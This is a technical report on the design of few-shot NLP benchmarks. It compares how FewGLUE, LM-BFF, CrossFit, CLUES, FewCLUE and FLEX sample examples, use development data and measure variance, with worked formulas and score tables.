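# How few-shot NLP benchmarks are designed: example sampling, development sets and deployment-like evaluation

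## What a few-shot benchmark is and what its designer must decide

A few-shot benchmark is a standard test of how well a language system performs a task after receiving only a handful of labelled examples, which are pieces of text paired with their correct answers. Most of the tasks are classification problems from natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language. For example, the system may have to sort film reviews into positive and negative or decide whether a tweet contains a complaint. Few-shot benchmarks differ in how many labelled examples a method may use, how the designer picks them and what else the method may consult. These differences affect the scores and can change which method ranks highest.

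### Data, prompts and scores

Machine learning researchers usually divide labelled data into three parts. A system learns from the training examples. Its builders use the development examples (many papers call them "validation" examples) to choose between versions of the system, such as two settings or two wordings of an instruction, or to decide when to stop training. They use the test examples only to compute the final score. A method's label budget consists of all the labelled examples it uses for training and development. Setting aside development examples matters little when there are 100,000 labels, but when there are only twenty, it leaves noticeably fewer to train on. Cross-validation partly solves this problem. It splits the training examples into several parts, trains on all but one, checks the result on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once.

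These systems start from a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Fine-tuning uses the labelled examples to update the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and puts the examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. A typical prompt contains an instruction, then a few news articles each followed by its category, then a new article whose category the model has to supply. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reserved the term "few-shot" for in-context learning, with "one-shot" for a single example and "zero-shot" for an instruction alone. Other researchers also apply "few-shot" to fine-tuning on a small sample, and this wider use has lasted.

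A shot is one labelled training example. A draw is the set of training examples sampled for a task, and a seed is the number that fixes a random process so that others can repeat it. Seeds matter because chance affects more than which examples are drawn. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) count the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples among the random factors that influence a result. In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) use "episode" to mean one complete few-shot problem, with its own draw of training examples and its own test examples.

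Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor score when one class is rare. Many few-shot evaluations use macro F1 instead. For a class $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of the system's "$c$" answers that are right, and recall $R_c$ is the share of the true $c$ cases that the system finds. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, give the standard definition for a set of classes $Y$:

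$$F1_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c + R_c}, \qquad F1_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{c \in Y} F1_c$$

Suppose that 10 of 100 tweets contain a complaint. A system that always answers "no complaint" is right on 90 of them. Its F1 is 0.95 for the common class and 0 for complaints, so its macro F1 is 0.47. A second system finds 6 of the 10 complaints and wrongly flags 6 other tweets. It is also right on 90 tweets, but its F1 scores are 0.94 and 0.55, so its macro F1 is 0.74. Macro F1, unlike accuracy, shows that the second system is better for finding complaints.

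### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the turn to small samples

Much few-shot testing grew out of two benchmark suites that were not themselves few-shot. One of them, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), combines nine English tasks from existing datasets. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether two questions mean the same thing, along with several versions of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The training sets range from 634 to 393,000 examples. *GLUE* includes small datasets to reward models that carry knowledge from one task to another. Researchers upload their system's answers to a website, which returns a score for each task and an average across all of them.

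GLUE remained a serious challenge for about a year. By July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4, above the estimated human average of 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with eight harder tasks, two of them kept from GLUE. The new suite's training sets range from 250 to about 101,000 examples. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the NLP community came to treat this kind of suite as a general marker of progress in language understanding. That standing, along with public training data, made the two suites an obvious source for anyone who wanted small samples of familiar tasks.

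The human estimate gave one of the first reasons to want few-shot benchmarks. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, obtained it from crowdworkers who had read brief instructions and worked through 20 examples of each task, whereas the models on the leaderboard had trained on all the available data. On matching questions from the website Quora, BERT, then a leading pretrained model, scored 89.3 per cent with 364,000 training examples, against 80.4 for the crowdworkers. With 1,000 examples it scored 77.8. Its average over all nine tasks fell from 80.5 to 68.5 when Nangia and Bowman limited it to at most 500 examples per task, and they suggested that later benchmarks concentrate on learning from smaller training sets. The comparison is rough, because 500 examples is still far more than 20, and some of the drop may have come from using the training settings that BERT's developers had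 reported, which may not suit small samples.

A year later, Brown and colleagues added three reasons. Collecting thousands of labels for every new task is expensive, and for many useful tasks nobody will do it. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can also pick up regularities that hold only in that dataset. And people seldom need more than a sentence of instruction or a couple of demonstrations to learn a new task.

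Both suites are now old. SuperGLUE is still used: *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) uses it as an intermediate test, between plain text prediction and multiple-choice questions. But *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the top models score close to the ceiling and differ by no more than statistical noise. Older benchmarks were saturated more often. Demonstrations also matter less than they did for strong models. On reasoning problems, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that zero-shot prompts mostly matched or beat few-shot ones, and that the examples served mainly to set the format of the answer. Demonstrations still matter for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one such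 model, uses demonstrations for standard reasoning tests and finds that their quality and length can change scores substantially. It omits them for harder problems, where they can make the model's reasoning too short.

### Five decisions

The designer of a few-shot benchmark must decide which tasks to include, how many examples to provide, how to sample them, how many times to sample, and what other data a method may use.

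The number of examples can be constant or vary from episode to episode. Brown and colleagues allowed as many examples as the prompt had room for, typically 10 to 100. FLEX varies the number between one and five per class. For in-context learning, I doubt that more examples are always better or that their number only sets the difficulty. Dwivedi and Soni gave five recent models between zero and eight examples in total of a news-sorting task with four categories. Two models did best with no examples, two with two, and one with eight. Their test had only 200 articles and a fixed pool of examples, so I would not rely on the best number found for any one model.

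 A benchmark that fixes one number may still favour whichever method happens to suit it.

The designer can draw the same number of examples from every class or draw at random from the whole pool. A random draw reflects the natural proportions but can miss rare classes. For instance, a class that makes up 5 per cent of the data will be absent from 44 per cent of random draws of 16 examples. A balanced draw prevents this, but it requires labels for a larger pool, which someone with a pile of unsorted documents doesn't have. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with 50 examples per task, draws at random for this reason.

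Repeating the draw takes computing time, especially for methods that fine-tune the model again for each draw. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, averaged over five draws because results may change dramatically with a new split of the data. Brown and colleagues drew new examples for every test item. This averages the effect of the draw over the whole test set, but the single score doesn't show how different the result might be for a user with one fixed set of examples. *MetaICL* (2021), which trains models to learn from examples in a prompt, uses five draws and reports the worst result alongside the average.

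Besides the few labelled examples, a method may have a development set, unlabelled texts from the same task, or labelled data from different tasks. Perez and colleagues use the term tuned few-shot learning for methods that train on few examples but choose their settings on a large development set, and true few-shot learning for methods that use only the few examples for both. They argue that tuned few-shot learning should be compared with ordinary training on the same total number of labels, since the development examples could have been used for training. RAFT permits unlabelled texts because a user would normally have them, while FLEX withholds them for its test tasks because collecting and filtering them can be costly. Both benchmarks let a system train on other tasks beforehand.

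The choice of tasks limits the designer's other choices. Academic datasets come with thousands of labels, so a designer can draw as many sets of examples as the computing budget allows. A task from real work may have only a few hundred labels. Academic suites also leave out some kinds of task. SuperGLUE's designers excluded tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as those on medical notes or scientific papers, because they wanted problems that most college-educated English speakers could solve. That is sensible in a test of general language understanding, but it excludes much of the work for which people might want a classifier.

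### What "16-shot" can mean

The number of examples is the figure that papers quote most readily, and it is ambiguous. *MetaICL* draws 16 examples in total. Gao and colleagues draw 16 per class and add a development set of the same size, and *CrossFit* (2021), a collection of 160 tasks for studying transfer between them, likewise gives 16 per class as its example for both the training and the development set. The label budgets are far apart:

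| Rule | Two classes | Six classes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in total | 16 | 16 |
| 16 per class | 32 | 96 |
| 16 per class, plus an equal development set | 64 | 192 |

The two-class column fits a task such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The six-class column fits TREC, one of the datasets that Gao and colleagues use, in which the system classifies questions by the type of answer they need, such as a person, a place or a number. With six classes, a "16-shot" score can rest on 16 labels or on 192, and the gap widens as the number of classes grows. A bank sorting customer queries into 77 types would need 2,464 labels under the last rule. Under the first, at least 61 of the types would have no examples.

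A small total number of examples has a similar effect in a prompt. In Dwivedi and Soni's news task, a two-example prompt can illustrate at most two of the four categories, so the model has to infer the others from the instruction. If "two-shot" meant two examples per category, the prompt would contain eight examples and illustrate all four.

### Comparing methods and predicting usefulness

Researchers want few-shot benchmarks to show which way of learning from few examples works best. Bragg and colleagues built FLEX because, they wrote, the field did not know which techniques were best, or even whether they beat simple baselines. Users want benchmarks to show how well a system will do on their own task. Alex and colleagues built RAFT for this purpose, to find out whether models could take over classification work that people had so far given to human research assistants.

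A comparison of methods needs control. Every method should get the same draws and the same label budget, and there should be enough episodes to tell a real difference from luck. The absolute level of the scores matters less. If a generous development set raises every method by five points, the ranking survives. A user who reads the score as a forecast, though, will be five points too hopeful. (If the development set helps one method by ten points and another not at all, the ranking goes wrong too.)

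A benchmark meant to predict how well a method will work for a user needs to resemble that user's task. It needs texts of the right kind and length, classes in realistic proportions, and about as many labeled examples as the user would be willing to produce. It also needs to report how much results vary between sets of examples, because the user will have only one set. An average over 90 episodes is a good basis for choosing between two methods, but a weaker one for predicting the result from a single set.

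Existing benchmarks serve these purposes unequally. Small samples cut from GLUE and SuperGLUE, such as FewGLUE with its 32 training examples per task, are useful for comparing methods on familiar problems but are of little help to a user with long documents or a rare class. FLEX has stricter controls and also aims for some realism, with uneven classes and varying numbers of examples, though its tasks still come from academic datasets. RAFT comes closest to a user's situation. It allows web searches and further training on other data, and requires entrants to submit only their predicted labels, which gives them roughly the freedom a user would have. But when one entry beats another, readers cannot tell from the leaderboard score alone whether the cause was a better way of learning from 50 examples, a larger model or a well-aimed search.

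## Small samples cut from GLUE and SuperGLUE

The easiest way to make a few-shot benchmark is to take a dataset that already has thousands of labels and ignore most of them. Many of the datasets in the early benchmarks of this kind came from GLUE and SuperGLUE, so this report calls these benchmarks GLUE-derived, even when they include other datasets. The researchers who built them in 2020 and 2021 agreed that results depend on which examples are kept, but one group concluded that everybody should train on the same sample, while another concluded that everybody should repeat the experiment on several.

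### GPT-3's 32 examples

When OpenAI tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE in 2020, its researchers put 32 labelled examples in the prompt for each task, because more would not reliably fit within the 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-3 could read at once. They drew the examples at random from the task's training set. For six of the eight tasks, they drew new examples for every test question. For each of the other two tasks, they used the same examples throughout. These were WSC, which asks whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun, and MultiRC, which asks whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct.

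GPT-3 averaged 71.8. A large version of BERT, fine-tuned on the full training sets, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system about 89.

Each prompt used 32 labeled examples, but the test as a whole used far more, so someone with only 32 labels could not have run it. BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task made of yes/no questions about a passage, has 9,427 training examples and 3,245 test questions. Drawing 32 examples for each test question takes 103,840 draws, so the average training example appeared in about eleven prompts.

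### FewGLUE: one sample for everyone

In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) set out to show that a far smaller model could match GPT-3. Ideally, they would have trained it on the examples used for GPT-3, but most tasks had no single set of examples, and they requested the sets for the other tasks without success. They therefore drew their own sample and published it as FewGLUE.

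Schick and Schütze shuffled each SuperGLUE training set with a fixed seed and kept the first 32 examples. They also took up to 20,000 more texts from each training set and removed the labels, to stand in for the unlabelled documents a user might have. Two inference tasks, RTE and CB, have very small training sets, so Schick and Schütze added texts from MNLI, a much larger inference dataset, to reach 20,000. COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event, has only 400 unlabelled texts, and WSC has 554.

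Three tasks needed special treatment, and here they followed earlier practice, mostly OpenAI's:

- For WSC they kept only positive examples, in which the pronoun does refer to the noun. Their method has the model supply the right noun, and a negative example shows only a wrong one.
- For MultiRC they kept 32 questions. Each question comes with several proposed answers, and each of those has its own label, so the sample holds more than 32 labelled examples.
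- For ReCoRD, in which the system fills a gap in a statement about a news article, they also kept 32 questions, which again make more than 32 training examples.

FewGLUE has no development set. Schick and Schütze reused the training settings from their earlier work unchanged and evaluated their models on SuperGLUE's official validation and test sets. SuperGLUE's operators keep the test labels private.

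It is unclear how OpenAI fit 32 examples into GPT-3's prompts for every task. Schick and Schütze calculated that FewGLUE's 32 MultiRC questions would take more than 10,000 tokens, about five times the size of GPT-3's context window. Unless OpenAI counted or shortened its examples differently, its prompts for that task must have contained fewer than 32.

### PET, the method behind FewGLUE

They tested pattern-exploiting training (PET), which Schick and Schütze (2020) had introduced earlier the same year in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*. PET turns a classification problem into a cloze question, a sentence with a gap for the language model to fill.

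Suppose that the task is to guess how many stars a customer gave a restaurant from the text of the review. A pattern says how to turn the review into a cloze question, for example by adding "All in all, it was ___." at the end. A verbalizer assigns a word to each label: "terrible" for one star, then "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". PET looks only at how well each of those five words fits the gap. Formally, let $P$ be the pattern, $v$ the verbalizer and $M(w \mid z)$ the score that the model gives to word $w$ in the gap of text $z$. The score of label $l$ for input $x$, and the probability that follows from it, are

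$$s(l \mid x) = M(v(l) \mid P(x)), \qquad q(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(l \mid x)}}{\sum_{l'} e^{s(l' \mid x)}}$$

Cloze questions help most when labels are scarce. Ordinary fine-tuning adds a new output layer to the model and trains it from scratch. Gao and colleagues point out that for a two-class task, this layer adds 2,048 weights to RoBERTa-large, the model they used, and there may be perhaps 32 examples to learn them from. A cloze question needs no new weights because the model has already learned to fill gaps.

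The full procedure has three stages:

1. The researcher writes several patterns and fine-tunes separate copies of the model on each, using the few labelled examples. In the FewGLUE experiments there were three copies per pattern. The original version of PET also keeps the model practising ordinary gap-filling on the unlabelled texts, so that it doesn't lose its general knowledge of language.
2. All the copies together (an ensemble) label the unlabelled texts. They assign probabilities instead of single answers, and patterns that did better on the training examples before any fine-tuning count for more.
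3. An ordinary classifier trains on these machine-made labels. This step, called distillation, replaces many models with one.

PET uses several patterns because a researcher without a large development set can't find out which one works. Schick and Schütze found that, with ten labelled restaurant reviews in total, the worst of their four patterns gave an accuracy of 39.6 per cent and the best gave 52.4. PET, which combined all four without any information about which was best, reached 52.9 per cent.

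A variant called iPET repeats the labelling over successive generations of models. Some of the models label a few of the unlabelled texts, favouring those with high-confidence predictions, and the next generation trains on the larger set. In the original experiments, each generation had five times as many training examples as the one before, until every model had at least 1,000.

PET's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows. On the restaurant reviews, ordinary fine-tuning with ten examples scored 21.1 per cent, about the same as guessing among five ratings. With 1,000 examples, it scored 63.0 per cent and PET scored 64.8 per cent.

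On SuperGLUE, Schick and Schütze used PET with ALBERT, which has 223 million weights compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. PET averaged 74.0 on the test sets and iPET 75.4, both above GPT-3's 71.8. This shows that a small model can do well with few labels, but it isn't a clean comparison of fine-tuning with in-context learning, because the models differed, GPT-3 was given different examples, and only PET used unlabelled texts. The unlabelled texts probably made little difference to accuracy, since on three tasks PET did slightly better when Schick and Schütze skipped distillation, the step that uses those texts, and used the ensemble directly.

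They also ran a more controlled test, giving another model, XLNet, the same 32 examples once through PET and once in the prompt. On CB, PET scored 88.7 per cent and prompting 56.3. On RTE, PET scored 60.4 per cent and prompting 49.5. The model and the examples were the same for both methods, so neither can explain the gaps.

Schick and Schütze argue for sharing the sample because PET's average over three tasks varied between 63.2 and 68.0 when they changed the random seed for drawing examples. If two groups each draw their own 32 examples, one may beat the other by several points through luck alone, and publishing the sample removes that unfairness. GPT-3's developers had told them that the exact choice of examples made little difference to GPT-3. Schick and Schütze suspected that this was because GPT-3 got less out of its examples, since going from one example to 32 improved most of its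 scores only slightly.

### LM-BFF: sixteen per class, drawn five times

Because of the same instability, Gao and colleagues rejected the fixed sample. They argued that several samples give a more robust measure of performance and a better estimate of its variance.

Their method, LM-BFF (short for "better few-shot fine-tuning of language models"), also fine-tunes a model on cloze questions. Unlike PET, it gets its patterns from a second model, T5, which fills in the words between a training sentence and the word that stands for its label. LM-BFF then fine-tunes on each candidate pattern and keeps the one that does best on the development set. It also differs from PET in placing one answered example from each class next to each input, chosen from the training examples that most resemble that input. It uses no unlabelled texts.

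For each draw of 16 training examples per class and a development set of the same size, Gao and colleagues try three learning rates and three batch sizes. They check each run every 100 steps and keep the version that scores best on that draw's development set. They report the mean and standard deviation of the scores across the five draws.

They applied this protocol to 15 tasks: eight from GLUE, the inference dataset SNLI, and six older sentence-classification datasets. For the GLUE tasks and SNLI, they used the published development sets as test sets. In STS-B, one of the GLUE tasks, the system rates how similar two sentences are instead of choosing a class, so they split the data at the median rating and treated the halves as two classes.

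The standard deviations show how much scores vary from sample to sample. On CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 33.9 with a standard deviation of 14.3, so the score from a single sample would have been a poor estimate of the average.

The two groups also disagreed about development data. Schick and Schütze used no development set, which Gao and colleagues compared to "shooting in the dark". Gao and colleagues used one but kept it as small as the training set, because a larger one raised scores and would have defeated the purpose of learning from limited data. Schick and Schütze's approach is stricter and needs half as many labels, but LM-BFF's depends less on the researcher's luck in picking settings.

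### CrossFit, CLUES and FewCLUE

Three benchmarks from 2021 were attempts to standardize these practices. Each comes with several predefined samples, so researchers can use the same samples and still measure how much scores vary between them.

*CrossFit* covers the widest range of tasks, with 160 from public English datasets, including classification, question answering and text generation. It tests transfer by first training a model on a group of "seen" tasks and then having it learn each "unseen" task from a few examples. The sampling follows LM-BFF, except that tasks without classes have 32 training examples in total. The designers fixed the test set before drawing any samples, so the score changes only with the training and development examples.

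Since the 160 tasks use different kinds of score, *CrossFit* averages relative gains. If $b_i$ is the score on task $i$ after fine-tuning on that task alone, and $a_i$ the score when the model has practised on the seen tasks first, the average relative gain over $n$ tasks is

$$\text{ARG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{a_i - b_i}{b_i}$$

A rise from 50 to 70 on one task and a fall from 40 to 30 on another are relative gains of 40 and −25 per cent, which average 7.5. The measure gives a lot of weight to tasks with a poor baseline, since going from 10 to 20 counts as 100 per cent and going from 80 to 90 as 12.5. With a random division of the tasks, plain training on all the seen tasks together gained 35 per cent, more than any of three meta-learning methods. The mix of seen tasks mattered less than one might expect. On ten unseen classification tasks, training on 45 other classification tasks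 gained 11.7 per cent, and training on 45 tasks of other kinds gained 11.9.

*CLUES* (Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues, 2021) was designed to compare models with people on six English tasks: judging film reviews, natural language inference, two kinds of reading comprehension, and two datasets for finding the names of people, places and organisations. Every answer is a piece of text or a set of pieces, so one scoring rule works for all six. Each task has five series of training sets with 10, 20 and 30 examples. Within a series, the larger sets contain the smaller ones, so if a score rises between 10 and 20 examples, the cause is the ten added examples and not a different first ten. There is no development set because Mukherjee and colleagues feared that users would train on it. They advise anyone who needs one to take it out of the training examples.

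The comparison between models and people also kept the test sets small. Having several people answer every question is expensive, so the film-review and inference tasks have only 210 test examples each. At 80 per cent accuracy, the test set alone contributes a standard error of about 2.8 points, and redrawing the training examples does not reduce it.

*FewCLUE* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) does the same for Chinese. Six of its nine tasks come from CLUE, a Chinese counterpart of GLUE that is unrelated to CLUES. Before building the benchmark, Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, who asked for varied tasks, 16 or 32 examples per class and plenty of unlabelled text. Tasks with up to three classes have 32 examples in total, tasks with four to 20 classes have 16 per class, and tasks with more than 20 have 8 per class. A task that involves choosing the right idiom from seven candidates has 42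 examples, six for each position of the correct answer. *FewCLUE* provides several pairs of training and development sets, a public test set for everyday research and a private one for the leaderboard.

FewCLUE also tests classification into many categories, which short two-class tasks cannot. One task sorts descriptions of phone apps into 119 categories, and another sorts scientific abstracts into 67. People scored only 66 per cent on the first and 68 per cent on the second. Across all nine tasks, the best system averaged 59.9 and people averaged 82.5.

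| Benchmark | Tasks | Shots | Draws | Development data | Unlabelled data | Private test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewGLUE, by Schick and Schütze | 8 | 32 in total, more for two tasks | 1 | None | Up to 20,000 texts per task | Yes |
| LM-BFF's protocol, by Gao and colleagues | 15 | 16 per class | 5 | As large as the training set | None | No |
| *CrossFit* | 160 | 16 per class, or 32 in total for tasks without classes | 5 | As large as the training set | None | No |
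| CLUES, by Mukherjee and colleagues | 6 | 10, 20 or 30 in total; per entity type when finding names | 5 | None | None | No |
| FewCLUE, by Xu and colleagues | 9 | 32 in total, or 16 or 8 per class; 42 for idioms | Several | About as large as the training set | Up to 20,000 texts for eight tasks | Yes |

### What sharing and redrawing cost

Using a single shared sample saves a lot of computing. For BoolQ, Schick and Schütze trained three models for each of six combinations of pattern and verbalizer. Each model took about 45 minutes on their graphics card, so the task took about 13.5 hours before distillation. Five samples would have taken nearly three days. LM-BFF's protocol requires nine fine-tuning runs per sample, which comes to 45 runs per task with five samples, and 675 runs to test one method on all 15 tasks.

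Sharing also makes a comparison fairer, but it does not remove the luck of the draw. Some samples are poor for every method, and sharing cancels that. Others happen to suit one method more than its rival, and sharing leaves this in place. Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviations of two methods' scores across draws, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. On one shared draw, the variance of the difference between the methods is

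$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

If each method's score has a standard deviation of 4 points across draws, and the two methods' scores on the same draw have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 5.7 points with separate draws, 4.0 with one shared draw, and 1.8 when averaged over five shared draws. Sharing draws helps, using several helps more, and a designer can do both, as CLUES does. The original disagreement seems to me to be more about computing budgets than principle.

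A fixed sample has another weakness that grows over time. If dozens of groups develop methods on the same 32 examples, they will tend to keep whatever works on those 32. Drawing new samples guards against this, although five draws give only a rough idea of how much scores vary between samples. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 0.6 and 2.9 times the calculated one.

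### Balanced classes come from a large labelled pool

LM-BFF, CrossFit and parts of FewCLUE give every class the same number of examples. LM-BFF could do this because it sampled from labelled training sets of 1,775 to 549,367 examples. Without such a set, someone would have to label $16/p$ documents on average to find 16 examples of a class that makes up a share $p$ of the documents. For a class with a 5 per cent share, that is 320 documents, or 640 with a development set of the same size, although a two-class task would use only 64 of them.

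A balanced training set can also teach a model the wrong frequency for each answer. In MRPC, a GLUE task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the answer is "yes" for about 68 per cent of the test pairs, but the few-shot training set is split evenly. (The 68 per cent is calculated from the F1 score of 81.2 that Gao and colleagues report for always answering "yes".) The effect would be much larger for a class that made up only 5 per cent of the test set.

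Eight examples for each of the 119 app categories in FewCLUE would make 952, but the training set has 928, presumably because some categories had fewer than eight examples even in a large pool.

FewGLUE's random draw avoids the artificial balance but can leave a rare class with very few examples. On CB, which has three classes, PET had a test accuracy of 87.2 per cent but a macro F1 of only 60.2. A system gets scores like these when it handles two classes well and almost never gets the third right. A user with 32 randomly chosen documents would have the same problem, so in this respect FewGLUE is closer to real use than a balanced sample is.

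All these benchmarks are also limited by the datasets they draw on. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that LM-BFF favours tasks with short inputs, few classes and a natural fill-in-the-blank form. Most of their test tasks are of that kind, and in one of them the average input is three words long. *CrossFit* excludes very long documents because most models of the time could not process them.

### Fixed examples and seeded draws today

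Both practices are still used to evaluate current language models, now mostly as settings in software. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness is a widely used program for running models on benchmarks. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, a task uses no examples by default. Whoever sets up the task can have the program draw examples at random, take the first few in the dataset, or use a list written into the task file. Taking the first few is risky if the file is sorted, since they may all belong to one class, and FewGLUE's designers shuffled the data before taking theirs.

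The random option is reproducible by default. lm-evaluation-harness' *CLI Reference* lists four seeds, each with a default value, and one of them controls the choice of examples. Two groups that use the default seeds, the same version and the same task file should therefore get the same examples. To follow Gao and colleagues, a user has to decide to change the seed that controls the examples, run the test again and report the spread, which takes computing time but no programming.

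The lm-evaluation-harness guide *your first task* still uses BoolQ, from SuperGLUE, as a worked example. Its configuration takes few-shot examples from the training set and names no test set, so the program computes the score on the validation set. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* describes a similar rule for another evaluation program, which takes examples from the training data if there is any and otherwise from the validation data.

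Some recent benchmarks go further and fix the exact wording of the examples. *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of making language models reason in fewer words. For its few-shot tests, GPT-4o drafted worked solutions and people checked them. The researchers fixed one list of these examples for each dataset and each number of examples (1, 4, 8 or 12), and used the same lists for every method and model "to eliminate sampling variance".

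Giving every method the same frozen list of examples cannot eliminate the variance that matters for a ranking, because a particular list may suit one method better than another. Huang and colleagues' results suggest this could happen. When they deliberately damaged the worked solutions, two methods that rely on very terse reasoning were harmed most and ordinary step-by-step reasoning least. Methods that react so differently to flaws in the examples may well react differently to a new set of examples.

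They also report that a method which writes an outline before filling in the details overtook ordinary step-by-step reasoning on a commonsense test with 4, 8 and 12 examples. That finding is based on only one list of examples of each length. A second set of lists would show whether the lead comes from the method or from the examples, and would require only another round of answers because the test involves no training.

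## Varying the number of examples: the FLEX benchmark and later evidence

Most of the few-shot benchmarks drawn from GLUE and SuperGLUE fix the number of examples in advance, usually at 32 in total or 16 per class. A fixed number is simple to state and easy for other groups to repeat, and it ensures that no method beats another because it had more examples. Testing at one size also takes fewer runs than testing at several.

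Users rarely have a round number of examples split evenly between classes. Someone sorting letters to a company might end up with eleven complaints, three compliments and one legal threat. *Few-Shot Learning with Embedded Class Models and Shot-Free Meta Training* (2019) calls the usual requirement of equal numbers for every class "an artificial and unnecessary restriction". Fixing the number can also distort comparisons, because researchers who know it can tune their methods to it.

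Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, measured this effect in image classification. They used prototypical networks, which convert each image into a list of numbers (an embedding), average the embeddings of each class's examples into a "prototype", and assign a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. Such a network learns by practising on many small problems, each with the same number of examples per class. Cao and colleagues varied that number and then tested each network with 1, 5 and 10 examples per class. These are the accuracies of their smaller network on five-class problems from a photograph dataset:

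| Examples per class in practice | Tested with 1 | Tested with 5 | Tested with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9 | 64.7 | 68.9 |
| 5 | 44.8 | 67.2 | 72.4 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 66.2 | 72.5 |
| Random, 1 to 10 | 49.4 | 68.0 | 72.3 |

The network trained on one-example tasks scores 8.9 points higher than the network trained on ten-example tasks when both are tested with one example, but 3.6 points lower when both are tested with ten.

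The reason lies in how noisy the prototypes are. If a class's embeddings have variance $\sigma^2$ around their mean, a prototype averaged from $k$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/k$, and the gap between a new image and its own prototype has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

This is $2\sigma^2$ with one example and $1.1\sigma^2$ with ten. The network performs best by clustering each class tightly when prototypes are noisy, but gains more from spreading the classes apart as prototypes become more reliable.

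Cao and colleagues describe training with random numbers of examples as mediocre at every test size. That seems too harsh for the network in the table, where this approach came first with one and five examples and nearly matched the best result with ten. With a larger network, it scored about a point below the model trained specifically for each test size. Varying the number therefore lowers performance only slightly, and it prepares a method for sizes that its developers did not choose.

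### How FLEX varies the number

Bragg and colleagues designed FLEX so that methods could not rely on a known number of examples or classes. They adapted the sampling from Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Dataset*, a benchmark built from ten image collections. FLEX has 12 test datasets, and its software creates each few-shot episode in four steps:

1. It chooses the classes. For five of the datasets, it draws a number from 5 to 10, or to the number available if that is smaller, and samples that many classes. For the other seven, it uses all the classes, of which there are between two and six.
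2. For each class separately, it draws a number of examples from 1 to 5, all equally likely.
3. It samples that many training examples at random.
4. It assembles a test set with the same number of examples from every class. These sets average about 470 examples.

Suppose that the dataset is HuffPost, in which the system sorts news headlines into categories. FLEX keeps 16 categories for testing. One episode might use seven of them:

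| Category | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3 | 67 |
| College | 1 | 67 |
| Divorce | 5 | 67 |
| Environment | 2 | 67 |
| Politics | 4 | 67 |
| Tech | 1 | 67 |
| Weddings | 5 | 67 |
| Total | 21 | 469 |

The method receives 21 labelled headlines and the names of the seven categories, but no development set or unlabelled headlines. The next episode might have ten categories and 34 examples. Each dataset has 90 such episodes, a number Bragg and colleagues chose to balance precision against the computation required. It also has 90 zero-shot episodes, in which the method receives only the category names.

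In this episode, weddings have five times as many training examples as tech, but the two are equally common in the test set, so a method that treated tech stories as rare would be wrong. In a user's random sample, an uneven split usually reflects how common the classes are. Meta-Dataset's training sets are closer to this because they include more examples of classes that are larger in the original collection, although its test sets are balanced too. FLEX mostly tests whether a method can ignore a misleading imbalance, which is useful to know but different from coping with rare classes.

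### Four kinds of transfer and the UniFew baseline

Few-shot researchers had been studying several kinds of transfer separately, and Bragg and colleagues wanted one benchmark for all of them. Three of them involve meta-training, in which a model practises on other labelled tasks before the test:

- **Class transfer:** the model meets new classes from a dataset it has practised on, such as new HuffPost categories.
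- **Domain transfer:** the model meets a familiar kind of task with new texts. For instance, it may practise on one natural language inference dataset and face another made from science questions.
- **Task transfer:** the model meets a kind of task that was absent from its practice, such as classifying questions by the type of answer they need.

In pretraining transfer, there is no meta-training at all. FLEX has one leaderboard for models without meta-training and another for models with it.

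Bragg and colleagues also built a baseline called UniFew, which rewrites every task as a multiple-choice question. To classify a headline, for example, it uses a prompt containing "Topic?", a lettered list of categories and the headline. UniFew is built on UnifiedQA, a model already trained on a large collection of questions and answers that included this format. Four prompt templates cover all of FLEX's datasets. In each few-shot episode, UniFew fine-tunes for 400 steps, whether it has two examples or fifty.

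| UniFew's mean accuracy | Class transfer | Domain transfer | Task transfer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no meta-training | 59.5 | 67.9 | 36.6 | 56.5 |
| Few-shot, no meta-training | 75.8 | 72.4 | 54.3 | 69.3 |
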